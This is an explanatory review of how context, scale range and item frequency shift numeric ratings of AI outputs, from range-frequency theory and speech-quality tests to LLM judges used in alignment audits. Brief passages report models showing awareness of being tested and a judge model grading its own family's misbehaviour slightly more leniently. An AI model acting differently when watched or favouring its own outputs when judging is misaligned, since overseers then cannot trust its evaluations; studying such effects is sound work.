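# Context and range effects on numeric ratings of AI outputs by humans and LLM judges

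## How a judgment of quality becomes a number

People and language models rate AI outputs on numeric scales, such as 1 to 5 for the quality of a synthetic voice, 1 to 7 for the toxicity of a sentence, or 1 to 10 for how badly a model behaved in a simulated conversation. The same output can receive different ratings depending on the other outputs in the test, the numbers and words on the scale, worked examples, and earlier scores. These differences are called context effects, and psychologists studied them in human judgment long before people began rating AI outputs.

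In a large test of 187 text-to-speech systems, listeners rated 38 recordings from system G, a 2011 entrant in the Blizzard Challenge, which is a recurring evaluation of such systems. For *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) played 32 of those recordings to new listeners in a test limited to the 11 systems that had scored highest in the large one. System G's average fell by 1.28 points on a scale that spans only four. The change in the other systems may not explain the whole drop, because the listeners were different and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that G's original rank was unreliable. They still take the drop as a sign of how strongly the rest of a test affects each score.

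### Ratings and comparisons

A Likert-style rating is a single judgment on an ordered numeric or labelled scale. It is named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, but a Likert scale in the strict sense is the combined score from a person's answers to a set of related statements, usually eight or more. If a survey measures trust in a chatbot with eight statements, each scored 1 to 5, totals range from 8 to 40, and odd wording in one statement matters less because the other seven also count. A single request to rate an answer from 1 to 5 lacks this safeguard. Summing does not protect against context effects, though, because a setting that raises every answer by half a point raises the total by four.

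AI evaluations mostly use single ratings and average them over raters or items. Speech researchers call this average the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners hear samples one at a time and choose a category for each. In Cooper and Yamagishi's tests, the categories ran from "Very Bad" (1) to "Very Good" (5). The researchers then average the numbers for each system.

These are absolute judgments, in which the rater assigns a value to a single output. In a comparative judgment, the rater picks the better of two outputs. The theory behind this goes back to Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. Educational assessors later applied the idea to student work, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). Judges compare pairs of responses, and a statistical procedure combines their choices into a common scale. Researchers who work with language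 models usually call the two formats pointwise and pairwise. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the pairwise task as a function from an instruction and two responses to the label of the preferred response, so the task uses no rating scale. In a third format, between these two, the judge ranks a whole group of outputs. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had the same judges score descriptions one by one, rank them in groups and compare them in pairs.

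Comparing two answers avoids having to turn quality into a number, but it has its own biases, such as a preference for the answer in a certain position. It also does not measure how good either answer is, so it cannot show when the better one is still dangerous. Pointwise scoring therefore remains important when someone needs a calibrated absolute value. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modelling (scoring outputs to train a model) among those uses.

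### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs. Its prompt typically contains the output, a criterion or a longer rubric, the permitted scores and sometimes a few graded examples. People use LLM judges mainly because human ratings are expensive to collect at scale. Fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment, according to an analysis of language generation papers cited in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026).

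Numeric scores from such judges now inform safety decisions. Anthropic has used an open-source toolbox called Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates a scenario and probes the model under study, and a judge model scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. In the September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes about 4,100 investigations per model, based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions. Claude Mythos 5 judged the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, with a maximum score of 10. One conclusion Anthropic drew from the averages was that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

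Some evaluators compare average ratings, as in that example, while others count how many items pass a cut-off. The later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses a 1-to-10 scale for signs of various internal states in the model. A score of 1 means the state is absent, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more means the state is connected to a concrete choice. Anthropic reported the share of transcripts scoring 6 or above, which was 43% for awareness of being tested. With this cut-off, a shift from 6 to 5 changes whether a transcript is counted, but a shift from 8 to 7 does not. The flip rate is the share of items whose decision changes in this way between two conditions.

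Outsiders sometimes can't tell where the cut-off is. In a biological-risk exercise for the same model, no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asked what higher number would have triggered the next safety threshold. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious method that gives no weight to absolute scores. Its judge scores features such as evasiveness and refusal, and the audit counts a model as unusual only if its scores differ significantly from those of baseline models evaluated under identical conditions.

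### The two-stage model

A simple model keeps the output and the number apart. Let *s* be the latent quality of an output, meaning its value on the judged dimension before anyone turns it into a number. "Quality" here covers any dimension, so for a toxicity rating *s* is the toxicity of the sentence. In context *k* the rater reports

*r* = *J<sub>k</sub>*(*s*),

where *J<sub>k</sub>* is the rule that converts latent quality into a rating. Context means the other items, scores, labels and examples that could affect the rating without changing the rated output. A context effect is a change in *J<sub>k</sub>* while *s* stays fixed.

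On a five-point scale, *J<sub>k</sub>* amounts to four cut-offs. As an invented example, suppose latent quality runs from 0 to 100. In a wide test, which includes some terrible outputs, the rater puts the cut-offs at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In a narrow test with only good outputs, the same rater puts them at 60, 70, 80 and 90.

| Output | Latent quality *s* | Rating in the wide test | Rating in the narrow test |
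|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 75 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 92 | 5 | 5 |

Within either test, a better output never gets a lower number than a worse one, because *J<sub>k</sub>* never falls as *s* rises. A and B get the same number in the wide test but different numbers in the narrow one. Comparing numbers across the tests can reverse the order. For example, A's 4 from the wide test is higher than B's 3 from the narrow test, although B is better.

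Real raters also vary from one occasion to the next, so *J<sub>k</sub>* is best read as their average response. A recording may sound worse to a listener who has just heard a cleaner one, or it may sound the same but get a stricter mark. The ratings alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the model treats both as changes in *J<sub>k</sub>* because the recording itself is the same. Range-frequency theory also predicts the shape of *J<sub>k</sub>* from the spread of the items and how often each level of quality occurs.

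An average score can change for reasons unrelated to *J<sub>k</sub>*, such as a different mix of scenarios. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores on some of its dimensions reflect this mix, and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Many of the scenarios give a model no occasion to produce, say, political propaganda, so they lower the average on that dimension even if every transcript is scored correctly. A context effect requires the same transcript to receive a different score, whereas a different mix of scenarios changes which transcripts the judge rates.

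Anthropic reports a test of this stricter kind in the same card. Claude models graded identical transcripts of unacceptable behaviour under two conditions: told that Claude had produced them, or told that another company's model had. Any difference therefore had to come from *J<sub>k</sub>*. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told the transcripts were Claude's.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared distortion

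Researchers often defend a set of ratings by showing that the raters agreed. To see what that establishes, take the simplest version of the model, in which context adds the same amount *b<sub>k</sub>* to every rating. Rater *i* gives output *j* the rating

*r<sub>ij</sub>* = *s<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>k</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*,

where *e<sub>ij</sub>* is that rater's own error. Subtract one rater's score for an output from another's and both *s<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* cancel, which leaves only the difference between the two errors. Disagreement therefore carries no information about *b<sub>k</sub>*. Correlations between raters do not either, since adding a constant to every rating leaves them unchanged. More raters will not help: their errors average out and the mean settles on *s<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>k</sub>*. Nor does the argument depend on the distortion being a constant. If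 a hundred people all adopt the narrow test's cut-offs from the table, all of them will give output B a 3, and agreement will be perfect.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected ratings from 10 people per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity, all on a 1-to-7 scale. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. These figures measure how closely people agree when they use the same scale and instructions, but not whether a different scale would have shifted everyone's ratings. Agreement between an LLM judge and human raters also can't reveal a distortion that both share.

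Panels of judges also have this limit. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) averages 1-to-10 ratings from two models made by different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaging reduces the effect of either model's quirks, but if the rubric raises both ratings by a point, the average rises by a point too. A smaller problem is that Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of the 893 transcripts, and where only one judge gave a score, that score was used without averaging. If one model is habitually stricter, those transcripts were scored with a different *J* from the rest.

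Researchers can detect the distortion only by varying the context. Rating the same output in contexts *k* and *m* gives an estimate of *b<sub>k</sub>* − *b<sub>m</sub>*, the difference between the two distortions, but does not show whether either context is neutral. Context can also vary by accident, as when each rater sees the items in a different random order. Part of the context effect then appears as disagreement between raters, so low agreement may reflect context more than differences of opinion.

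### Two ranges and three anchors

"Range" has two meanings in this literature. The stimulus range is the distance between the worst and the best item in the set being rated. The response range is the set of numbers the rater may use. Cooper and Yamagishi kept the response range at 1 to 5 and narrowed the stimulus range, by cutting the set from 187 systems to 93, 46, 23 and finally 11. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did the reverse. Their judges scored the same sentences on four response ranges (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), and the researchers then converted everything to the 1-to-7 scale. A linear conversion of this kind is

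*r′* = 1 + 6 × (*r* − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

so that 50 out of 100, 0 on the scale from −3 to 3, and 0.5 on the unit scale all become 4. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not guarantee that a judge who says 50 on one scale would have said 4 on the other.

"Anchor" is worse, with three meanings:

- An endpoint label is the wording attached to the lowest or highest number, such as "Very Bad" and "Very Good". Some authors call any described point on the scale an anchor.
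- A reference anchor is an example output that shows the rater what a certain point on the scale looks like. MUSHRA listening tests, whose name stands for Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor, include such samples among the recordings.
- A prior-score anchor is a number from an earlier judgment that the rater can see, for example another reviewer's 8 out of 10.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff use the word both for values on the scale and for the example sentences in some of their prompts. No sentence had an average human rating of 7, the top of the scale, so they accepted any sentence with an average of 6.7 or more as an example of a 7. A judge that takes these examples literally would give a 7 to sentences that people rated slightly lower on average.

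Because "anchor" has more than one meaning, sound advice can look contradictory. Researchers recommend anchors, usually meaning reference anchors, to correct drifting scales, but they also warn against anchoring bias, which usually means the pull of a prior score.

### The direction of a shift, and what else is in view

Contrast is a shift of a rating away from its context, and assimilation is a shift towards it. An average answer shows contrast if it gets a lower mark because the answers around it are excellent, which fits system G's fall among the top 11. The same answer shows assimilation if it gets a higher mark because the rater has just seen a 9. Both terms describe the direction of the shift, not its cause.

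The rating procedure determines what a rater has in view. An LLM judge receives one output per prompt in single-item grading and several in batched grading, where its score for one output can depend on the others. A listener in a MOS test hears samples one at a time but remembers the earlier ones. An LLM judge that starts each item with a fresh prompt has no such memory. Its context consists of the rubric, the scale, any examples and whatever expectations it acquired in training. Findings about listeners therefore may not apply to such a judge, even though both rate one item at a time.

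### Ordinal and interval scales

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order, so a 4 is better than a 3 by an unspecified amount. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers also represent equal differences in quality, so the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Averaging ratings requires an interval scale. Suppose system X receives two ratings of 3 and system Y receives a 2 and a 5. Y has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. But if ratings of 1 to 5 correspond to latent qualities of 0, 10, 50, 60 and 65, X averages 50 and Y averages 37.5, so X is better.

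Ratings are ordinal by construction, and evaluators routinely treat them as interval data. The practice goes furthest where the judge's score is itself an average. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates how well a response accords with human values from 0 to 100. The researchers do not simply take the number the judge is most likely to give. They weight every number by the probability the judge assigns to it and add up the results:

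score = Σ *i* × *P*(*i*), for *i* from 0 to 100.

A judge that puts 60% on 30 and 40% on 40 thus yields 34. This preserves information about the judge's uncertainty that a single rating would discard, but 34 represents quality four tenths of the way from 30 to 40 only if distances on the judge's scale correspond to distances in quality. Context can also alter that correspondence. In the invented table above, one rating step in the middle of the wide test covers 20 points of latent quality, compared with 10 in the narrow test, so a one-point gap between two systems can represent twice the difference in quality in the wide test.

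## Range-frequency theory

The two-stage model does not specify how the rule *J<sub>k</sub>*, which turns latent quality into a rating, depends on the other items in the set. Range-frequency theory offers an answer. Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1960s from experiments on how people rate simple properties such as the size of squares. He proposed that a rating is a compromise between two tendencies. The range principle is the tendency to give equal parts of the scale to equal parts of the stimulus range. On a five-point scale, this alone would space the four cut-offs evenly between the worst item and the best. The frequency principle is the tendency to use each category equally often, which alone would put a fifth of the items in each category, even if the cut-offs were then unevenly spaced.

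### The formulas

Take an output of latent quality *s* in a set of *N* outputs with no ties. Its range value is its position between the worst output and the best:

*R* = (*s* − *s*<sub>min</sub>) / (*s*<sub>max</sub> − *s*<sub>min</sub>).

Its frequency value is its position in the ranking, counted from the worst output:

*F* = (rank − 1) / (*N* − 1).

Both run from 0 to 1. The judgment is their weighted average,

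*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*,

where *w*, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of the range principle. To get a rating on a five-point scale, compute 1 + 4*J*. On a seven-point scale it is 1 + 6*J*.

Parducci's *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* uses *w* for the weight of range, while Birnbaum and Rouvere's *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (2023) uses it for the weight of frequency. This difference can mislead anyone comparing fitted values from different papers. The two conventions coincide at *w* = 0.5, and Birnbaum and Rouvere note that fitted weights are typically about 0.5.

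Here is what the model predicts, with *w* = 0.5, for an output of latent quality 60 in three different sets:

| Latent qualities in the set | *R* | *F* | *J* | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, **60**, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 3.5 |
| 20, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2.5 |
| 50, **60**, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 1.9 |

The first two sets have the same worst and best outputs, so *R* does not change. The output's rating drops one point because its rank falls from second best to second worst, which is a pure frequency effect. Between the second and third sets, its rank stays the same, but the worst output improves from 20 to 50. This puts the output close to the bottom of the range, and its rating drops another 0.6 points. The fractional ratings are predicted averages.

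The frequency principle also makes ratings rise fastest where the items are crowded. In the second set, the rating rises 1.5 points as quality goes from 20 to 60 and 0.75 points as it goes from 80 to 90, so a given difference in quality changes the rating twice as much in the crowded part.

Parducci suggested that raters spread their ratings evenly over the categories because doing so may transmit the most information. A rater makes the most distinctions a five-point scale allows by using each number equally often, and very few by giving almost every output a 4. In Michael Birnbaum's extension of the theory from the 1970s, the frequency principle pulls ratings towards whatever distribution the rater has in mind, which need not be even. He gives the example of a teacher who awards fewer As than Bs or Cs, and few Ds and Fs.

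### The average rating depends on skew

The ranks in a set of *N* outputs are always 1, 2, and so on up to *N*. The frequency values therefore always add up to

[0 + 1 + … + (*N* − 1)] / (*N* − 1) = *N* / 2,

and their average is one half, however good or bad the outputs are. Only the range values can move the average judgment:

mean *J* = ½ + *w* × (mean *s* − midpoint) / (*s*<sub>max</sub> − *s*<sub>min</sub>),

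where the midpoint lies halfway between the worst output and the best. The fraction on the right measures skew. It is negative when most outputs lie near the bottom of the range with a few far above them, which statisticians call positive skew, and positive when most lie near the top (negative skew).

The three sets in the table have mean qualities of 50, 70 and 76, and their predicted mean ratings are 2.75, 3.25 and 3.04. The third set is the second with its worst output replaced by a better one, yet its predicted mean rating is lower. The replacement raises the mean quality by 6 points but the midpoint of the range by 15, so the other outputs look worse by comparison.

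Parducci tested this prediction with money in 1968. Participants turned over cards, won the number of cents shown and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. In one condition the payoffs ran from 1 to 21 cents, with the larger ones more frequent. In the other they ran from 7 to 27 cents, with the smaller ones more frequent. Every participant won an average of 14 cents per trial. With *w* = 0.5, the formula predicts mean ratings of about 4.5 and 3.5, and the observed means were 4.5 and 3.4. None of the 30 people in the second condition had an average rating as high as 4.5.

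Parducci also calculates the effect of raising half of the 21-cent payoffs in the first condition to 30 cents. Predicted mean satisfaction falls from 4.5 to 4.0, because the new maximum makes all the other payoffs lower relative to the range.

In a negatively skewed set, the overall mean rating is higher because most items are near the top, but an item in the middle of the range is rated lower because most of the others outrank it. Parducci lists ten comparisons from published experiments on squares, dot patterns, sweetness, numbers, money and faces. In all ten, the overall mean was higher under negative skew, by 6% to 28% of the scale, and the mid-range item was rated lower, by 11% to 42%. On a five-point scale, the shift for the mid-range item would be 0.4 to 1.7 points. Parducci compiled the list from data available to him, not through a systematic review.

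### Adaptation-level theory

Parducci was arguing against adaptation-level theory, which the American psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1947. In this theory, all of a person's relevant experience, both in the experiment and before it, merges into a single reference value called the adaptation level (AL). This is a weighted average, and a stimulus that matches it seems neutral. The rating of any other stimulus *s* depends on how far it lies above or below that value, *s* − AL. When sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical quantity, the average is geometric. For two objects of 100 and 400 grams that count equally in the average, the adaptation level is 200 grams rather than the arithmetic mean of 250.

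For most experiments the two theories predict the same direction. If a set contains many weak stimuli, the adaptation level is low, so a medium stimulus lies above it and gets a high rating. Range-frequency theory also predicts a high rating, because the medium stimulus outranks most of the others. To separate the theories, an experimenter has to change an item's rank while holding the mean of the set constant. Take an output of quality 60 in these two invented sets:

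- 20, 50, 55, 60, 100
- 20, 25, 60, 80, 100

Both sets have a mean of 57, a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 100. If the adaptation level is that mean, the output should receive the same rating in both sets. Range-frequency theory with *w* = 0.5 predicts a rating of 3.5 in the first set and 3.0 in the second, where one fewer item ranks below the output.

Birnbaum ran a large test of this sort in 1974. He asked people to judge the magnitude of numerals, which ranged from 108 to 992, in nine different distributions. Numerals have known values and are unlikely to be misread, yet the context effects were large. In one pair of distributions that Parducci compares, a numeral near the middle of the range was rated 21% of the scale lower under negative skew, while the mean of all ratings was 19% higher. The pattern across the nine distributions fitted range-frequency theory. It contradicted both adaptation-level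 theory and correlation-regression theory, in which a rating depends on the standard deviation of the set as well as its mean.

Birnbaum used the same data to estimate the subjective size of the numerals from their ratings. Because the theory predicts how each distribution distorts the ratings, he could look for one set of subjective values that accounted for the ratings under all nine distributions. Those values rose almost linearly with the numerals, flattening slightly towards the top. The fit also supported treating the steps of the rating scale as equal once context is taken into account, which is a more limited claim than that raw ratings form an interval scale.

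### The dispute over salaries

Research on pay reopened the question of whether rank matters at all. Decision by sampling, a theory Stewart and colleagues proposed in 2006, holds that people call to mind a sample of comparable items and judge only by rank within it, so the rating depends on *F* alone. Brown and colleagues concluded in 2008 that rank largely determines how satisfied people are with a salary. In 2021, Putnam-Farr and Morewedge argued instead that people summarise a group by its mean and its extremes. Someone paid above the mean compares her salary with the mean and the highest salary, while someone paid below it uses the mean and the lowest. They called this ensemble theory, and one of their studies found no significant effect of rank.

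Wort and colleagues replied in 2022 that this did not rule out an effect of rank. They suggested that people infer a bell-shaped distribution from the mean and the extremes, then judge a salary by the rank it would have in that distribution. Birnbaum and Rouvere argued that the original experiments were not designed to give a powerful test of rank, and ran two experiments of their own.

In the first, 325 people recruited online imagined finding a list of what 22 equally qualified colleagues earned for the same work. They rated how happy they would be with each salary, from 1 to 7. There were two lists, each running from $40,000 to $52,000, and each participant saw one. Seven salaries appeared on both lists, but the remaining fifteen clustered in different places, so the shared salaries had different ranks. The table gives the ranks of the five shared salaries between the extremes, and the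 ratings that range-frequency theory predicts with equal weights:

| Salary | Rank in list 1 | Rank in list 2 | Predicted rating, list 1 | Predicted rating, list 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42,000 | 7 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| $44,000 | 8 | 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $46,000 | 9 | 14 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| $48,000 | 15 | 15 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $50,000 | 21 | 16 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The two curves on a graph of these predictions cross twice, at $44,000 and $48,000. Theories that use only the mean, the spread or the extremes cannot produce two crossings. They also mispredict satisfaction with the middle salary. List 2 has a higher mean than list 1, about $46,400 against $45,700, so a comparison with the mean should make $46,000 no more satisfying in list 2 than in list 1.

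The observed curves crossed twice, near the predicted points. The differences at $42,000, $46,000 and $50,000 were all significant and in the predicted direction. This is good evidence for an effect of rank, but the main analysis leaves out 104 people with unusual response patterns, such as giving every salary the same rating. Of these, 64 saw list 1 and only 40 saw list 2, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Random assignment therefore no longer guarantees that the remaining groups were alike, although a general difference between them seems unlikely to make the curves cross twice near the predicted points.

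The second experiment held rank constant and varied the extremes. Thirteen salaries had the same ranks in four lists of 19. The lowest salary in each list was $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was $52,000 or $70,000. The main analysis covered 500 people, mostly students. For $46,000, which was always tenth, the equal-weight model predicts a rating of 4.8 in the list from $26,000 to $52,000 and 3.1 in the list from $40,000 to $70,000. The first of these lists produced the highest ratings of the four and the second the lowest. Ratings rose most steeply with salary in the list with the narrowest range. If people had judged by rank alone, the thirteen salaries should have received the same ratings in all four lists.

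Range-frequency theory also makes a prediction that does not depend on how people value money. When each salary keeps the same rank across lists, its *F* is constant, and only the linear stretching of the range differs between lists. Plotting the ratings from one list against those from another should therefore give a straight line. For the two lists just described, ensemble theory predicts a sharp bend, with the lower part more than seven times as steep as the upper part. The average ratings lay close to a straight line.

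Of the six theories Birnbaum and Rouvere compare, only range-frequency theory accounts for both results. It predicted the directions of the effects more accurately than their sizes. In the first experiment, average ratings ran only from 1.6 to 5.6, while the simple model predicts 1 to 7. In the second, the differences between lists were smaller than predicted.

### Fewer categories, larger shifts

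The frequency effect depends on the number of response categories and the number of distinct stimuli. Parducci reported in 1982, and again with Douglas Wedell in 1986, that the gap between ratings from positively and negatively skewed sets shrinks as the number of categories grows, which is called the category effect. The gap widens as the number of distinct stimuli increases. Parducci found that how often each stimulus appeared had little effect on ratings when there were only five stimuli and a 100-point scale.

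Context effects can persist even on a fine scale. In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1982), students rated the darkness of 11 squares filled with between 12 and 90 dots. Six squares were the same for everyone, and the other five were either sparse, with 14 to 23 dots, or dense, with 47 to 77. On the five-point scale, the shared squares got higher ratings among sparse squares than among dense ones, as the theory predicts. The shift was still large on the 100-point scale. The number of distinct stimuli may explain the difference from Parducci's result, because a rater with five stimuli and 100 numbers can easily give each stimulus its own number and keep to it, which is harder with 11.

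A line scale, on which raters mark a point between two labelled ends, is the extreme case because it has no categories. Norman Anderson, a psychologist who developed methods for measuring judgments, described an unpublished 1970 study with Leon in which people rated the seriousness of crimes and the likableness of vegetables on a 200-millimetre line. The average responses showed no context effects. But another unpublished study, by Vollmecke in 1987, found that context affected sweetness ratings about as much on a line as on a nine-point scale.

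Schifferstein and Frijters (1992), in *Contextual and sequential effects on judgments of sweetness intensity*, compared ratings on a 150-millimetre line with ratings on a seven-point scale. Twenty-four students tasted five strengths of sugar solution, from 0.1 to 1.6 moles per litre, and used each format for one part of the session. For half of the students, the weakest solution came up 11 times in every 25 tastings and the strongest once; for the other half, these frequencies were reversed. Students who tasted mostly weak solutions rated every strength as sweeter, on both scales. After converting the line marks to seven points, the researchers found no significant difference between the formats.

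So a line scale does not by itself protect ratings from context. The sweetness result is also evidence against the idea that five stimuli are too few to produce an effect on a fine scale, though tasters may find it harder to recognise a repeated solution than viewers do a repeated pattern of dots. People already have firm views about how serious a burglary is or how much they like spinach, so the other items in a study may have less influence on their ratings. That could explain the null result for crimes and vegetables just as well as the line scale does.

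### Does context change perception or the use of the scale?

The two-stage model does not distinguish a change in raters' impressions from a change in how they use the numbers, because single ratings cannot separate the two. The difference matters when correcting ratings. If only the use of the scale has changed, the items within a set keep their order and a suitable rescaling can undo the distortion. But if the impressions have changed, the raters may actually value the items differently.

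In a second experiment with the dot patterns, Mellers and Birnbaum asked students to judge how much darker one square was than another, and how many times as dark. When students rated squares singly, the gap between two light squares was wide and the gap between two dark squares was narrow in a mostly sparse set, and the reverse was true in a mostly dense set. Judgments of difference did not change in this way, as they should have if the gaps reflected what people saw. The gaps between single ratings failed to predict which differences people judged to be larger, and the darkness values estimated from the pairs were about the same in both sets. The context had therefore changed only how people converted impressions into responses.

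Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, reached the same conclusion with material closer to ordinary evaluation. They gave 160 students the exam scores of imaginary classmates and asked them to rate each classmate's performance from 1 ("Very Very Bad") to 9 ("Very Very Good"). Most of the students saw two scores per classmate. The class was mostly weak in one condition and mostly strong in the other, and 40 pairs of scores appeared in both.

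The data suggest that judges combined each student's two exam scores first and that the class affected only the final rating, which would not change the order of the students. Judges could instead have compared each score with the class's scores on that exam and then combined the two impressions. In that case the order could change with the class, because a student with scores of 15 and 25 might rank above one with 5 and 35 in one class and below in the other. But the underlying values of the scores were almost identical in the two classes, even for judges who were shown a chart of the score distribution to encourage them to compare each score with the class.

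The effect of extra points on one exam nonetheless depended on the score on the other. In the weak class, extra points raised the rating most for classmates who had done badly on the other exam, and in the strong class for those who had done well. This pattern followed from the shape of the rating rule, which is steep where many classmates perform at similar levels, but an analyst who saw only one class might have attributed it to how people weigh uneven performance. A finding that fluency matters more in inaccurate chatbot answers than in accurate ones could likewise come from the shape of the rating rule.

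In one case, a third experiment described in the 1982 paper, context did change the impressions themselves. Students compared the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles, or judged the total intensity of the two, and the range and spacing of the dot patterns changed their estimated values. No physical unit equates darkness with size, so people may have matched the two by relative position, treating a pattern as "large" in darkness if it was dark for its set. A person who has to trade off an answer's accuracy against its tone may be making a similar comparison. If so, a correction applied to the overall rating would come too late, because context would already have altered the balance between the two qualities. This extrapolates from dot patterns and circles, and the exam scores, which were two measures of the same sort, showed no such change.

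### Which items count as context?

The worked examples assume that the context is only the set of items shown. Real raters also draw on past experience, which Helson called residual context. In 1963, Rethlingshafer and Hinckley asked people of different ages when an adult is neither young nor old. The average answer was 36 among children of about ten, 41 among students and 49 among people in their seventies. Parducci agreed that past experience affects judgments, but treated it as part of a distribution instead of folding it into one average.

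Salary ratings show the problem clearly. In Birnbaum and Rouvere's first experiment, 34 people rated every salary 1 and 14 rated every salary 7. Some of the first group commented that nobody could live on so little, while some of the second found the same salaries unbelievably high. The list hardly affected these people's ratings. Others wrote that they would be unhappy in any firm that paid equals differently, so some of the uniform 1s may express a view about fairness. Residual context may also explain why average ratings covered less of the scale than predicted, if people were saving the extreme numbers for salaries they knew of beyond the list.

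Birnbaum and Rouvere tried to infer the context people were using. They sorted full-time workers into four income groups and estimated the distribution of salaries that would make range-frequency theory reproduce each group's ratings. The estimated range ran from about $27,000 to $58,000 for people earning under $40,000, and from about $39,000 to $69,000 for those earning $85,000 or more. The range is higher for the higher earners, as expected, and the fitted curves match the ratings closely. But the match is weak evidence for the theory, because the analysis assumed the theory and fitted four adjustable numbers per group. Birnbaum and Rouvere also advise caution about the estimates outside the range of salaries they used.

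The theory's main weakness is that it can fit many different patterns of ratings if the analyst may choose the context after seeing them. When the set of items is known in advance, the theory makes precise predictions that can be proved wrong. The strongest tests therefore randomly assign people to different sets and compare ratings of the items the sets share, so that differences in personal history average out. Testing whether the theory describes listening tests or LLM judges requires the same approach.

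The context might form throughout a session, as the rater keeps a running sense of rank, or it might form early, with the first items setting a scale that the rater then tries to apply consistently. In a mostly weak set, the first few items are likely to be weak. A rater who spreads them over the scale, and later gives similar items similar numbers, will rate a medium item highly all session. This would look like the frequency principle even if the rater had no tendency to use the categories equally often.

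Schifferstein and Frijters provide some support for the idea that people settle early on how to use the scale. In a second experiment, 30 people tasted the five sugar solutions equally often, and the researchers examined how each rating depended on the tastings before it. A strong solution slightly lowered the rating of the next one, but the effect was gone by the tasting after that. Such small carry-over effects do not readily add up to the large shifts produced by a skewed set. Schifferstein and Frijters argue that the context forms at the beginning of the session, while carry-over continues throughout.

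However, consistency with early responses is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the salary experiments people read the full list before rating anything, and in the dot experiments all 11 squares were on one sheet. Nobody had to guess the rest of the set from the first few items, yet the ratings still depended on rank. Parducci also found in 1963 that context effects were similar whether people saw the stimuli one at a time or all together. Early responses may still matter more in a long session with one item at a time, where a rater has committed to dozens of numbers before the best item appears.

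## Range and frequency effects when people rate AI output

Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, however good or bad the samples are. Audio researchers call this range-equalizing bias, and it is essentially the range principle. Among AI outputs, synthetic speech has the most direct experimental evidence of this effect.

### Re-rating the best of 187 speech systems

Cooper and Yamagishi started from an existing test of 187 systems, which included text-to-speech, voice conversion (making one speaker sound like another) and some recordings of natural speech. They ranked the systems by average score and ran new tests on roughly the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%. The 200 new listeners were all native English speakers, and each took part in only one test, so nobody applied a standard formed in a test with a wider range of quality.

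| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original scores (top 11) | Largest fall in a system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

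In the original test, the top 11 systems received more than 3,300 ratings, none of which was a 1. New listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. Scores fell most for the systems near the bottom of each new test, while scores for some of the best rose slightly. The largest rise was 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader. The ratings stretched downwards, as the range principle predicts when the worst systems are removed.

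The listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones, even in the narrowest test. Cooper and Yamagishi infer that people keep some sense of absolute quality while adjusting to the set. That is plausible, since everyone knows what a human voice sounds like, but the skew alone doesn't establish it. Five of the 11 "systems" were natural speech, and if about half the items are close to the top of the range, a listener who judged only by position in the range would also give many high ratings.

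### Other explanations for the falls

The experiment cannot separate range from frequency, because removing the weakest systems changed both. System G, which fell 1.28 points, originally outscored at least 176 others but came last in the final test. It lost both its rank and its distance from the worst item, so both principles predict a lower rating.

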